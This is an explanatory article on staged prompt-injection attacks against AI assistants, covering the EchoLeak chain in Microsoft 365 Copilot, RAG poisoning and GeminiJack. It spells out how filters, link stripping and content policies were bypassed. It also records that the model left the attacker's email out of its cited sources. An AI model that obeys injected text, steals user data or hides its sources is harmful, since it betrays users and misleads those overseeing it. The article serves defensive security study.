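# Staged attacks on AI assistants: from poisoned documents to stolen data

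## What is a staged attack on an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is an application in which a language model reads data and uses tools on a user's behalf. In a staged attack, someone who has no account with an organisation steals its data by writing a text that its assistant will later read. The text can be an email, a support ticket, a web page or a PDF, and it contains instructions for the model. If the model follows them, the assistant looks up private data with its user's access rights and sends it to the attacker. This sequence is an attack chain, in which each stage makes the next one possible. The attacker needs no stolen password, and most of the steps are part of the assistant's normal work.

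### One firm and one PDF

Brandt Pumps, a fictional firm, has bought an AI assistant for its office staff. Ines, who works in purchasing, receives a quotation from a valve supplier as a PDF and asks the assistant to summarize it. The assistant can also search her mail and display images in its chat window, and these three functions are enough for the whole attack.

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model receives Ines's request only as part of the context, which is all the text it processes before it produces a reply, whoever wrote it. The context starts with the system prompt, where the developer sets out what the assistant is for, what it should refuse and which tools it has. Ines's request comes next, followed by the text of the PDF once the assistant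 has opened the attachment.

A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a short structured request for a mail search, and the program around it runs the search with Ines's access rights and adds the results to the context. Retrieval is a search that selects documents likely to be relevant to a question and adds passages from them to the context. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address in its reply, and Ines's chat window fetches the image from that address.

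Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the cycle as $a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$. At step *t*, the model *f* produces an action *a*, either a tool call or a message to the user. Its inputs are the user's prompt *p*, the memory *M* (which includes the system prompt) and the trajectory *Tr*, the record of every earlier action and its result. The PDF's text was the result of an action, so it belongs to the trajectory and is part of the input to every later step of Ines's task, including steps unrelated to the PDF.

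### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model has no place for such a barrier. The model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from quoted text.

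The failure does not require an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock email client whose model had instructions to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. One message was a friendly note about a team event that included a request to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

They also measured the problem. In one test item, the model had to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ended by asking what people call a group of crows. A model that treats the passage only as data has no reason to write "murder". The separation score is based on the questions a model answers when they appear in the instructions, and is the share of those it no longer answers when they appear in the data. Nine models scored between 13% and 73%, and the larger model of a family tended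 to do worse. A better-worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to generate the test and still failed on hundreds of items. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the seven other models that allowed it to about 95% on average. However, it also made them less likely to answer the question when it was a proper instruction, which they did 50% of the time, down from 68%.

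Those models date from 2024. Developers now use tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and train models to give tool output the least authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four models to identify which role each model assigns to a piece of text. When text written like a user's request appeared inside tags marking it as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that the classifiers rated least likely to be user text to 70% for those they rated most likely. The four models are mid-sized, and it is not yet known whether the largest models work the same way.

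Injected instructions often fail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that there is a good chance a model will obey them, but he does not treat it as certain. Some recent systems resist them far better than that. Anthropic commissioned a test of its programming tool, Claude Code, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in a mode that automatically blocks dangerous actions. Willison, who reported the result in August 2026, wants independent confirmation. The test also does not show why the attempts failed. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, most models ignored plain injected commands almost every time, but obeyed in more than half of the trials when the injected text imitated a role the model trusts. They think the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but still could not tell where a text came from. If they are right, a good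 score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection uses text to make a model depart from the instructions it should be following. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on command, a case that Willison quotes from *The Economist*. The incident embarrassed DPD, but no customer lost any data.

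In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content that the model will read, and the user becomes the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, described tools to them in an initial prompt (web search, mail, an address book and a memory) and fed them prepared content. In one demonstration, an assistant followed instructions in an email to read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts. In another, the model copied part of the injected text into its memory, and the text took effect again when the model read that memory in a later session.

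They also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page steered the conversation even when the user could not see them, and Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they were in the page. These qualitative demonstrations show that an attack can come through a web page, but they give little idea of how often it works.

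A poisoned document is an email, file, ticket, web page or invitation that carries such instructions. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that injected text only has to be readable by the model. A human reader may therefore see nothing odd in the document, for example when the text is white on a white page.

Instructions in a document are often legitimate, however. If Ines asks the assistant to complete the supplier's order form according to the notes on its second page, the model should follow the notes. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect injection only if the model follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The order form does not meet the second condition, because following the notes is part of what Ines asked for. A check that flags every instruction in every document would block the order form as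 well as the attack.

### Borrowed access

Privilege escalation means gaining the use of access rights that nobody gave the attacker. The valve supplier has no right to read Ines's mail, but her assistant does. If the supplier's text can steer the assistant, the supplier can use the assistant's access to her mail without having any of its own.

Other papers use "privilege escalation" differently. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which treats these attacks as a new type of malware, reserves the term for jailbreaking, which is overcoming a model's trained refusals. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) applies it to text that rises to a higher level of instruction than the one it came from. For instance, an assistant might copy a line from a web page into a task for a second assistant, which then reads the line as its user's request. The difference between jailbreaking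 and borrowed access matters for the PDF because the assistant is meant to search mail, so there is no refusal to overcome. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that when the injected text asks only for things the model would do anyway, getting it into the context may be enough.

Security engineers knew the underlying pattern long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) contains a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user specify a file for debugging output. One user specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

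The compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the operators who installed it, but Hardy explains that it had no way to specify which authority it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

Ines's assistant is a deputy in the same position. The mail server checks whether the assistant may search her mail, and it may. But the comparison is imperfect because, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), the doubt in the older cases was about which party the deputy was serving, while with an assistant it is about what the user intended. The assistant is working for Ines throughout, but an access list can't show whether she wanted it to search her mail. David C calls language models "inherently confusable"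 for this reason, and argues that developers should limit what a misled model can do, since they cannot expect to prevent the confusion altogether.

Common software does little by default to limit staged attacks. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three toolkits for building assistants: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools the model can use, but none checks whether a specific call, with its specific values, is allowed unless the developer adds that check. Without it, a request to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts goes through if the account number has the right format, no matter whose account it is. The audit was done by one independent researcher and involved no attack on a live service. A companion test of 27 models suggests that the missing check matters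 in practice. The cheaper models, which suit high-volume work, attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models. These attempts took place in a sealed test environment, and the missing check could have stopped them.

### Willison's three conditions

Borrowed access alone does not amount to theft, because the data also has to reach the attacker. Willison names three conditions which together make theft possible, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

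- access to private data, which at Brandt Pumps is the mailbox
- exposure to untrusted content, which is the PDF
- a way to communicate with the outside, which is the image display

Each condition has an ordinary business use, and a firm may well switch them on at different times without anyone considering the combination. The third is the easiest to overlook, because an assistant that cannot send email may still load an image, call a web service or offer the user a link, and any of these can carry data in the web address. Removing any one condition stops this particular theft, but a poisoned document can still cause other harm, such as distorting the summary, as Greshake and colleagues showed with Bing Chat.

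### Four stages, from delivery to exit

The attack on Brandt Pumps has four stages: delivery, takeover, access and exit. Delivery ends when the attacker's text is in the model's context. Here, that text is a paragraph in white letters, placed between the quotation's price table and its terms of payment. The attacker may be the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's email. Ines sees a normal quotation, but the assistant's software extracts all the text, including the white letters. If the firm runs an input filter, which tries to detect injected instructions before the model reads them, the paragraph must also get past it.

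Takeover happens when the model's next action serves the attacker. Ines asked for a summary, but the model writes a request to search her mail for competing offers. It can still produce the summary afterwards, and a careful attacker will want it to, since a missing summary would make Ines suspicious.

At the access stage, Ines's assistant sends the mail server a valid search, and the server returns three rival quotations, which enter the assistant's context. Privilege escalation happens here, because the attacker now controls how Ines's access rights are used.

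The exit stage needs an exit channel, which is any route by which data from the context reaches the attacker. The assistant's reply contains a decent summary with an image below it. The image's address points to the attacker's server, and the model has added the three prices to the end of that address. To fetch the image, the chat window sends the whole address to the server, which logs it, without Ines clicking on anything. An attack that needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant is called a zero-click attack. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, allowed this kind of attack.

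A demonstration from September 2025 closely resembles the invented Brandt Pumps case. Abi Raghuram reported that a PDF with white text on a white background could make the assistant in Notion, a service for shared documents, leak data from the team that used it. According to Willison, when asked to summarise the PDF, the assistant read a list of clients and put their names and revenue figures in a web search directed at an outside server. The stages are the same as in the invented case, except that the data left through a search tool instead of an image.

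Longer attacks have more than these four stages. Brodt and colleagues describe seven, including two that the theft of three prices doesn't need: persistence, in which the instructions survive in the assistant's memory, and lateral movement, in which they spread to other users or systems.

### A leak as result and as means

With the quotations, the attacker wants the prices themselves, so the attack ends once privilege escalation has led to the leak. But suppose the attacker uses the white paragraph to make the assistant search for password-reset messages instead. Willison uses this example to show how little an attacker has to do. The attacker sends an email telling the assistant to forward the reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. The attacker can then use those messages to set a new password for one of Ines's accounts and log in as her, so the leak leads to further privilege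 escalation.

The second kind of access is also more useful to an attacker. Borrowed access lasts only while the model keeps following the injected text, and it is limited to what the assistant's tools can do. An attacker with a working password no longer needs the assistant, so the firm can't stop that attacker by switching off image display the next morning.

A download link can act as a key, just as a password can. In May 2026 Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could leak data. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that already contain authorisation, so anyone who obtains a link can fetch the file. The link is short enough to fit in an image's address, however large the file is.

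## What does a complete attack chain look like?

EchoLeak went through all four stages, from delivery to exit, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw and published the details after Microsoft had fixed it. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* by Ravia (2025), the head of Aim Labs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the chain step by step in *EchoLeak*, but they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. Almost everything known about how it worked therefore comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks.

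### The attacker and the victim

The attacker in Aim's scenario has no account at the target company, so they cannot type anything into its Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Reddy and Gujral add that the email must get past the company's spam filter, which a message with no attachment or malware could plausibly do.

The victim is an employee who asks Copilot an ordinary work question. To answer it, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the context. If the search selects the attacker's email, the email's text enters the same context as the company's documents. Aim made this more likely by sending one long email with passages on many common office topics.

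In Ravia's account, the attack starts only when the employee asks Copilot a question that triggers retrieval of the email. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker may have to wait for a suitable question, and Ravia does not say how often Copilot retrieved the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the attack could start without a question.

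The attacker also doesn't need to know what the company has on file, because they can ask for the most sensitive information in the context, as they did in this email, and leave the choice to the model. The context could include the earlier conversation, any documents that Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. At Brandt Pumps the model had to run an extra mail search for the attacker, but here the employee's own question could bring the private data into the context.

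### An email that looked harmless

Microsoft's first safeguard was a set of input classifiers trained to recognise indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack). Aim got past them by phrasing the email's instructions as requests to the employee who received it and never mentioning Copilot, AI or assistants.

Office mail is full of instructions. A manager might ask someone to collect the figures for a project, put them in a certain format and leave one document out of the reply. Such a message isn't suspicious, because a person will read it and decide whether to comply. A filter can pick out injected instructions only if they differ from normal mail, for example by addressing a machine or telling it to disregard its earlier instructions. Aim's email had no such feature, and Copilot's model followed the email's instructions even though they appeared to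 be meant for someone else.

Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. He blames this partly on a shortage of good training data, since injected instructions can use almost any topic, tone or language and developers have few real examples. He says the bypass was easy but doesn't say how many versions Aim tried before one got through.

### Links in two notations

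Aim now controlled Copilot's reply. Copilot could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the data had to leave through that reply. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images, and the chat window turns this into formatted text. Aim's first idea was a link to the attacker's server with the secret at the end of the address, but Microsoft had designed Copilot's software to remove links to outside sites before the user saw the reply.

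Markdown, however, allows two ways of writing a link. The address usually comes directly after the link text, but it can also appear elsewhere in the reply, matched to the text by a shared label. The safeguard failed because the removal step recognised only the usual form, while the chat window displayed both as working links.

This was already a complete attack chain, but it only worked if the user clicked the link. Aim then replaced the link with an image so that no click was needed. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the removal step also missed the second form for images. The browser would send the secret when it loaded the image, as at Brandt Pumps.

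### A permitted server that passed the request on

A third safeguard, Copilot's Content Security Policy, stopped the browser from fetching the image. A website can send the browser such a policy to limit what its pages may load. Copilot's policy allowed images only from listed servers, and the attacker's server was not on the list.

The list had about 30 entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and several covered every server under a domain. The browser checks only whether the address it is about to contact is on the list. This keeps data in only if none of the permitted servers will forward a request to an outside address.

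Aim went through the permitted services and found two that would fetch content from other sites. The first, part of Microsoft's internal website service SharePoint, fetched content to embed in a page. It worked only after the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The second, part of Teams, did the same without an invitation. In the final version, the image's address pointed to Teams and included a parameter containing the attacker's address with the secret attached. Because Teams was on the allowlist, the browser sent the request, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server.

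Willison (2025) and Ravia disagree about this last step. In a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's article, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the visitor's browser on to another site. Ravia writes that the browser would not have followed a redirect when it expected an image, and says Microsoft's server made the request instead. If Ravia is right, the employee's computer never contacted the attacker, and a company watching its own network would have seen only a connection to Microsoft.

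### The missing source

Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer. An unfamiliar email in that list might have made the employee suspicious, but too late to stop the leak, because the image loads while the reply is appearing on the screen. To avoid that suspicion, Aim's email asked its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the list.

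This safeguard works only if the model reports its sources faithfully, even when one of them is an attack. But the attacker was already steering the model's output, which included the list of sources. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### Which steps were AI failures?

Three of the steps were failures of AI models. The classifier let the email through, and the language model followed the email's instructions and then left the email out of its sources. The other two failures could occur on a website with no AI in it. Incomplete filters have long been a problem for sites that display text written by strangers. The Teams flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests for them. Reddy and Gujral note that this type of flaw has its own category in OWASP's 2021 list of the ten main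 risks for web applications. Browsers are supposed to load images automatically, so that step was not a flaw.

The attack required both kinds of failure. An outsider could exploit the gap in Copilot's link removal only by controlling what Copilot's reply contained, which the injected email made possible. The email alone could have corrupted an answer but not sent any data out.

They also differ in how well a developer can repair them. A developer can make the removal step recognise the second notation, or stop the Teams server from fetching arbitrary addresses, and then test the repair. The classifier has no comparable repair, because nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a request.

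### A low-privilege program and a high-privilege one

Ravia compares the attack with an older weakness in operating systems. On Unix systems, some programs run with the rights of their owner, no matter who starts them. For example, any user can run the command for changing a password, which writes to a file that only the administrator could otherwise change. If a user can trick such a program into using those rights for something else, it becomes a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did.

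In the comparison, the email is a program with few rights, the language model is the program with many, and the company's documents are the protected file. The email could not open a document itself, but it could get the model to use the documents in its context. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

The comparison describes the borrowed access well, but it makes the fix look easier than it is. The operating system identifies the user who started the password program, so the program can block changes to anyone else's password. A language model gets no equally reliable information about whose request it is carrying out.

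### Repair and severity

Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but that further problems emerged in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before publishing its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

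The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. In the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack worked over a network, was not complicated, required no account or user action, and could expose a great deal of confidential data.

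The gap comes from two other ratings. Microsoft judged that the attacker could also alter some information, while the database recorded no such effect. Microsoft also rated the scope as "changed", meaning that a flaw in one component affects resources controlled by another, while the database rated it as unchanged. The difference in scope matters more for staged attacks. It depends on whether Copilot and the mailbox count as one system, so that the attacker took data from the system that had the flaw, or as two, so that the attacker used one to get into the other. Aim's description is closer to the second view.

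No exploitation of EchoLeak is known. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure. A lack of customer complaints would not prove much, since the attack hid its source and left little for a victim to notice. Microsoft was in a better position to know, because the requests would have gone through its Teams servers, but it did not tell Goldman how it had checked.

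### Was EchoLeak the first attack of its kind?

Aim's article claims several firsts for EchoLeak, some much broader than others. The most careful claim is that EchoLeak is the first zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product that exploits an AI weakness, needs no specific user behaviour and does not restrict which data the attacker can take. Elsewhere, Ravia calls it the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. Reddy and Gujral go further still, calling it the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to extract data from a production system.

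Most of the parts were at least a year old. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko showed that an image's address could carry chat data out of ChatGPT (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). Microsoft received a report of an image leak in one of its own products that same month and fixed it in June (Embrace The Red, *Bing Chat*). In June 2024, *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) listed five earlier products with the same weakness, including Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

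The closest precedent for getting the data out is an attack on Google's chatbot Bard. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a Google document with instructions that made Bard put part of the conversation in an image's address. Google's Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown servers but permitted them from Google's own domains. One of these domains hosted Apps Script, a service where anyone can run small programs, so the attacker's program could receive the data at a permitted address. Google confirmed a fix in October 2023, a month after it received the report.

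Two demonstrations from 2024 targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an email that made Copilot search for other emails, such as messages with login codes, and hide their text in a link using invisible characters. He had first reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed that report within a day as low severity. Rehberger objected that the rating would be wrong if the characters were part of a chain. Three weeks later he submitted the whole chain, and Microsoft opened a case.

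Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) reports that a single email, Teams message or calendar invitation could give an outsider control of Copilot, even if the victim never opened it. Zenity counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which prevented the attack, and claimed it could also send data out through Bing searches. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) describes one of Zenity's videos, which shows a more limited leak. Copilot looked up whether a company's quarterly earnings were above a certain figure, searched for one of two web pages depending on the answer, and showed the user a link. If the user clicked it, the attacker learned only whether earnings were above that figure.

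| Demonstration | How the instructions arrived | What the victim had to do | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2023 | in text copied from a prepared website | paste the text into the chat | automatically loaded image |
| Bard, September 2023 | in a Google document | bring the document into the chat | image address on a permitted Google service |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Rehberger), February 2024 | in an email or shared document | use Copilot on it, then click a link | invisible characters in the link |
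| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Zenity Labs), August 2024 | in an email | ask for a summary, then click a link | choice between two web pages |
| EchoLeak, January 2025 | in an email | ask Copilot a work question | image address on a permitted Microsoft service |

Aim's careful claim holds up in this comparison. In each of the earlier cases, the victim had to click a link or bring the attacker's text into the conversation, and EchoLeak required neither. The difference is small for Bard, where the image loaded without a click, and lies mainly in how the document entered the chat.

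The broader claims about EchoLeak are harder to defend. It was not the first practical demonstration, because researchers had already extracted data from Bard and Copilot when both were live products. Reddy and Gujral call the earlier attacks largely theoretical because no breaches were confirmed, but no breach through EchoLeak has been confirmed either.

Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products" and thought that Aim's term "LLM scope violation" was unnecessary. He was describing the general pattern, so his view is compatible with Aim's narrower claim about a particular combination of steps. The earlier attacks do make Microsoft's allowlist harder to excuse, because the Bard report had shown in 2023 that such a list fails if a permitted domain hosts a service that an attacker can use. Copilot's list still had that weakness in January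 2025.

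## How does a poisoned document reach the model past the input filter?

EchoLeak could begin only after Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email from among the employee's other files and messages. An attacker who relies on retrieval therefore needs a document that the search will select and the input filter won't block. Ines's PDF was a simpler case because she told the assistant to open it, so no search had to select it.

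### How the search selects passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant bases its answers on retrieved passages. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into passages and gives each one to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects receive similar vectors. The software has to split documents because embedding models accept only a limited length of text (512 tokens for one common model). Splitting also lets the search return only the relevant paragraph of a long report.

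When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares it with the vectors of the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. To get the top of the fraction, the software multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. The software adds the *K* passages with the highest scores to the context. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) set *K* to 5 in their experiments in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

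Suppose vectors have only two numbers, *K* is 2, and someone at Brandt Pumps asks how many days of leave she gets. Her question has the vector (4, 3), and the collection holds three passages.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook on leave | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Canteen opening hours | (0, 5) | 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |
| Attacker's command to collect passwords | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |

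The software selects the handbook and the canteen hours. The canteen hours don't help her, but they rank above the attacker's command, which is about an unrelated subject. The attacker then adds a few sentences about leave in front of the command, and the passage's vector becomes (12, 5). Its similarity rises to 63 / (5 × 13), or 0.97, so it ranks first and displaces the canteen hours. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the formula is the same, and it compares subjects regardless of who wrote the passage.

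### Who can add to the collection

The attacker needs a way to put text where the assistant searches, and this rarely requires a break-in. Anyone can add text to a mailbox by sending an email. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) also lists web pages, product reviews and support tickets as places to plant text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes insiders who can write to a private collection and attackers who edit Wikipedia, and cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

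A poisoned support ticket in a shared collection threatens every employee whose question retrieves it, not just one recipient as a poisoned email would. Brodt and colleagues point out that the number of victims can grow without further effort from the attacker. The attacker can also plant the ticket weeks before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. A filter that checks only what the user types will miss the attack because the employee's question is harmless, so the filter has to check the retrieved text as well.

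### Covering many topics

A single short email is close in meaning to questions on only one subject, so the attacker has to hope that the employee asks about that subject. According to Ravia, the retrieval rate is still poor when the attacker researches the target's likely questions. Aim's solution, "RAG spraying", spreads the attacker's text over as many subjects as possible.

An attacker can reach more of an employee's questions by planting passages on many topics. If each of 20 office topics accounts for 2% of the questions, a passage on one topic could be retrieved for 2% of them, and 20 passages, one per topic, could be retrieved for 40%. The attacker could send 20 emails or, as Aim did, one long email that the software would split into passages. Aim's email repeated the same instructions under headings such as onboarding, common HR questions and leave of absence, so that each passage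 would have a different vector.

Aim had first considered a less visible method. Scrambling a few characters, such as writing 5 for s, should change a text's vector but leave the text readable for the language model. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its scrambled copy fell as low as 0.7. But to spread the copies evenly, Aim would have needed to know which embedding model Copilot used, and Microsoft had not published that. Ravia also concedes that Copilot's search may not use vectors at all. Even with the plain headings, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

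### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues studied how to get a planted text retrieved more than a year before EchoLeak became public. They wanted to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, and stole no data. They reasoned that the search has to return the planted text, and the text then has to cause the model to give that answer.

Each poisoned document had one part to get it selected and another to persuade the model. The first part was the target question itself, since no text is more similar to a question than the question. The persuasive part was a short false passage written by GPT-4, such as a report that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. Opening with the question required no knowledge of the search system. In a second version, the attacker knew the inner workings of the embedding model and could calculate a better opening.

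In one test, researchers planted five texts for each target question in collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, and the search returned five passages per question. Without inside knowledge of the search system, the attack made Google's PaLM 2 give the wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions, 100 per collection. Each planted text needed one part that repeated the question, so that the search would return it, and another that led the model to the wrong answer. On the smallest collection, the search always returned texts that only repeated the question, but the model gave the wrong answer in just 3% of cases.

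These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the exact question and planted five texts to compete for the five retrieval places. On the smallest collection, about 96% of the passages the model received were the attacker's, with almost no correct text among them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

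Even so, the design is difficult for input filters that look for injected instructions, because the false passage about Tim Cook contains none.

### Getting a command retrieved

To steal data, the attacker does need an instruction, and instructions are harder to get retrieved because they rarely concern the subject of the user's question. Chang and colleagues criticize earlier tests for avoiding this difficulty. In some, the user asked the assistant to reply to the latest email, which was the attacker's, and in others the collection contained a single malicious text.

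They instead planted one text at a time in 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and tried 100 ordinary questions on each. A plain injected command never ranked in the top five on any collection. They then put a short opening in front of the command. To find it, a program tried many candidates, got the resulting vectors from the embedding model, and kept adjusting the candidates towards those most similar to the question. On seven collections, an opening of five to ten tokens got the command retrieved almost every time. On two harder ones, the rate typically exceeded 80% with about 15 tokens. Finding an opening for one question with OpenAI's embedding model cost 21 cents.

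The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the legitimate documents answered the question. In the collection of 8.8 million documents, the fifth-best legitimate passage had an average similarity to the question of about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed. A firm with several good documents on expense claims is therefore safer when staff ask about expenses than a firm with none.

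As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker has to guess the question, and it helps to guess the embedding model too. When Chang and colleagues optimised an opening on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and used it against OpenAI's model, only 10% of attempts succeeded. Openings optimised for OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average against other models. The researchers suspect that a real attacker would need to know something about the target's embedding model or make a good guess.

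Aim's success with plain headings is consistent with the finding that ordinary commands are never retrieved. The plain command in that test didn't mention the subject of the question, but Aim's headings did. An employee's mailbox may also contain few good answers to a general question about onboarding, so Aim's text could have faced weak competition.

The two academic studies also differ on how well repeating the question works. Zou and colleagues found it was nearly always enough to get the planted text retrieved, while Chang and colleagues found it much less effective, with about 20% retrieval on their hardest collection. The rest of the planted text probably explains much of the difference. The false passages in PoisonedRAG were already about the question, and on one collection 99% of them were retrieved without the question in front. A general command moves the text's vector away from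 the subject, so the text depends more on its opening to be retrieved.

### GeminiJack and shared documents

A shared document can enter an employee's searchable files without the employee opening it. Noma Security showed how an attacker could use this against Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant tools for companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* summarises the attack, which Noma named GeminiJack.

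The attacker shares a normal-looking Google document with hidden instructions. When an employee later runs a routine search, Gemini retrieves the document along with the firm's own files. The instructions tell Gemini to look for sensitive terms in the data it can search and to send the results out through an image URL. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, calendar invitations and emails could also carry the instructions.

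GeminiJack resembles EchoLeak but shows more clearly how a firm's own settings determine what outsiders can add to the text an assistant searches. An administrator chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise may search, and it keeps access to them for every question. If those sources include documents that outsiders can share or calendars they can write to, every search covers both internal and external text. An administrator who connects the company calendar is probably thinking more about the meetings in it than about the strangers who can send invitations.

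Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. Google confirmed receipt in August, and Noma published the details on 8 December, after Google had fixed the flaw. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search systems, work with the underlying retrieval and indexing. It also fully separated the two products. Infosecurity Magazine does not explain how these changes keep Gemini from following instructions in a retrieved document. Noma's researchers expect more attacks of the same kind.

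### How a classifier decides

An input filter is often a classifier, a model trained on examples of harmless and injected text. It is usually far smaller than the assistant's model. The classifier gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the software treats the text as an attack and may remove it, stop the task or ask a person how to proceed.

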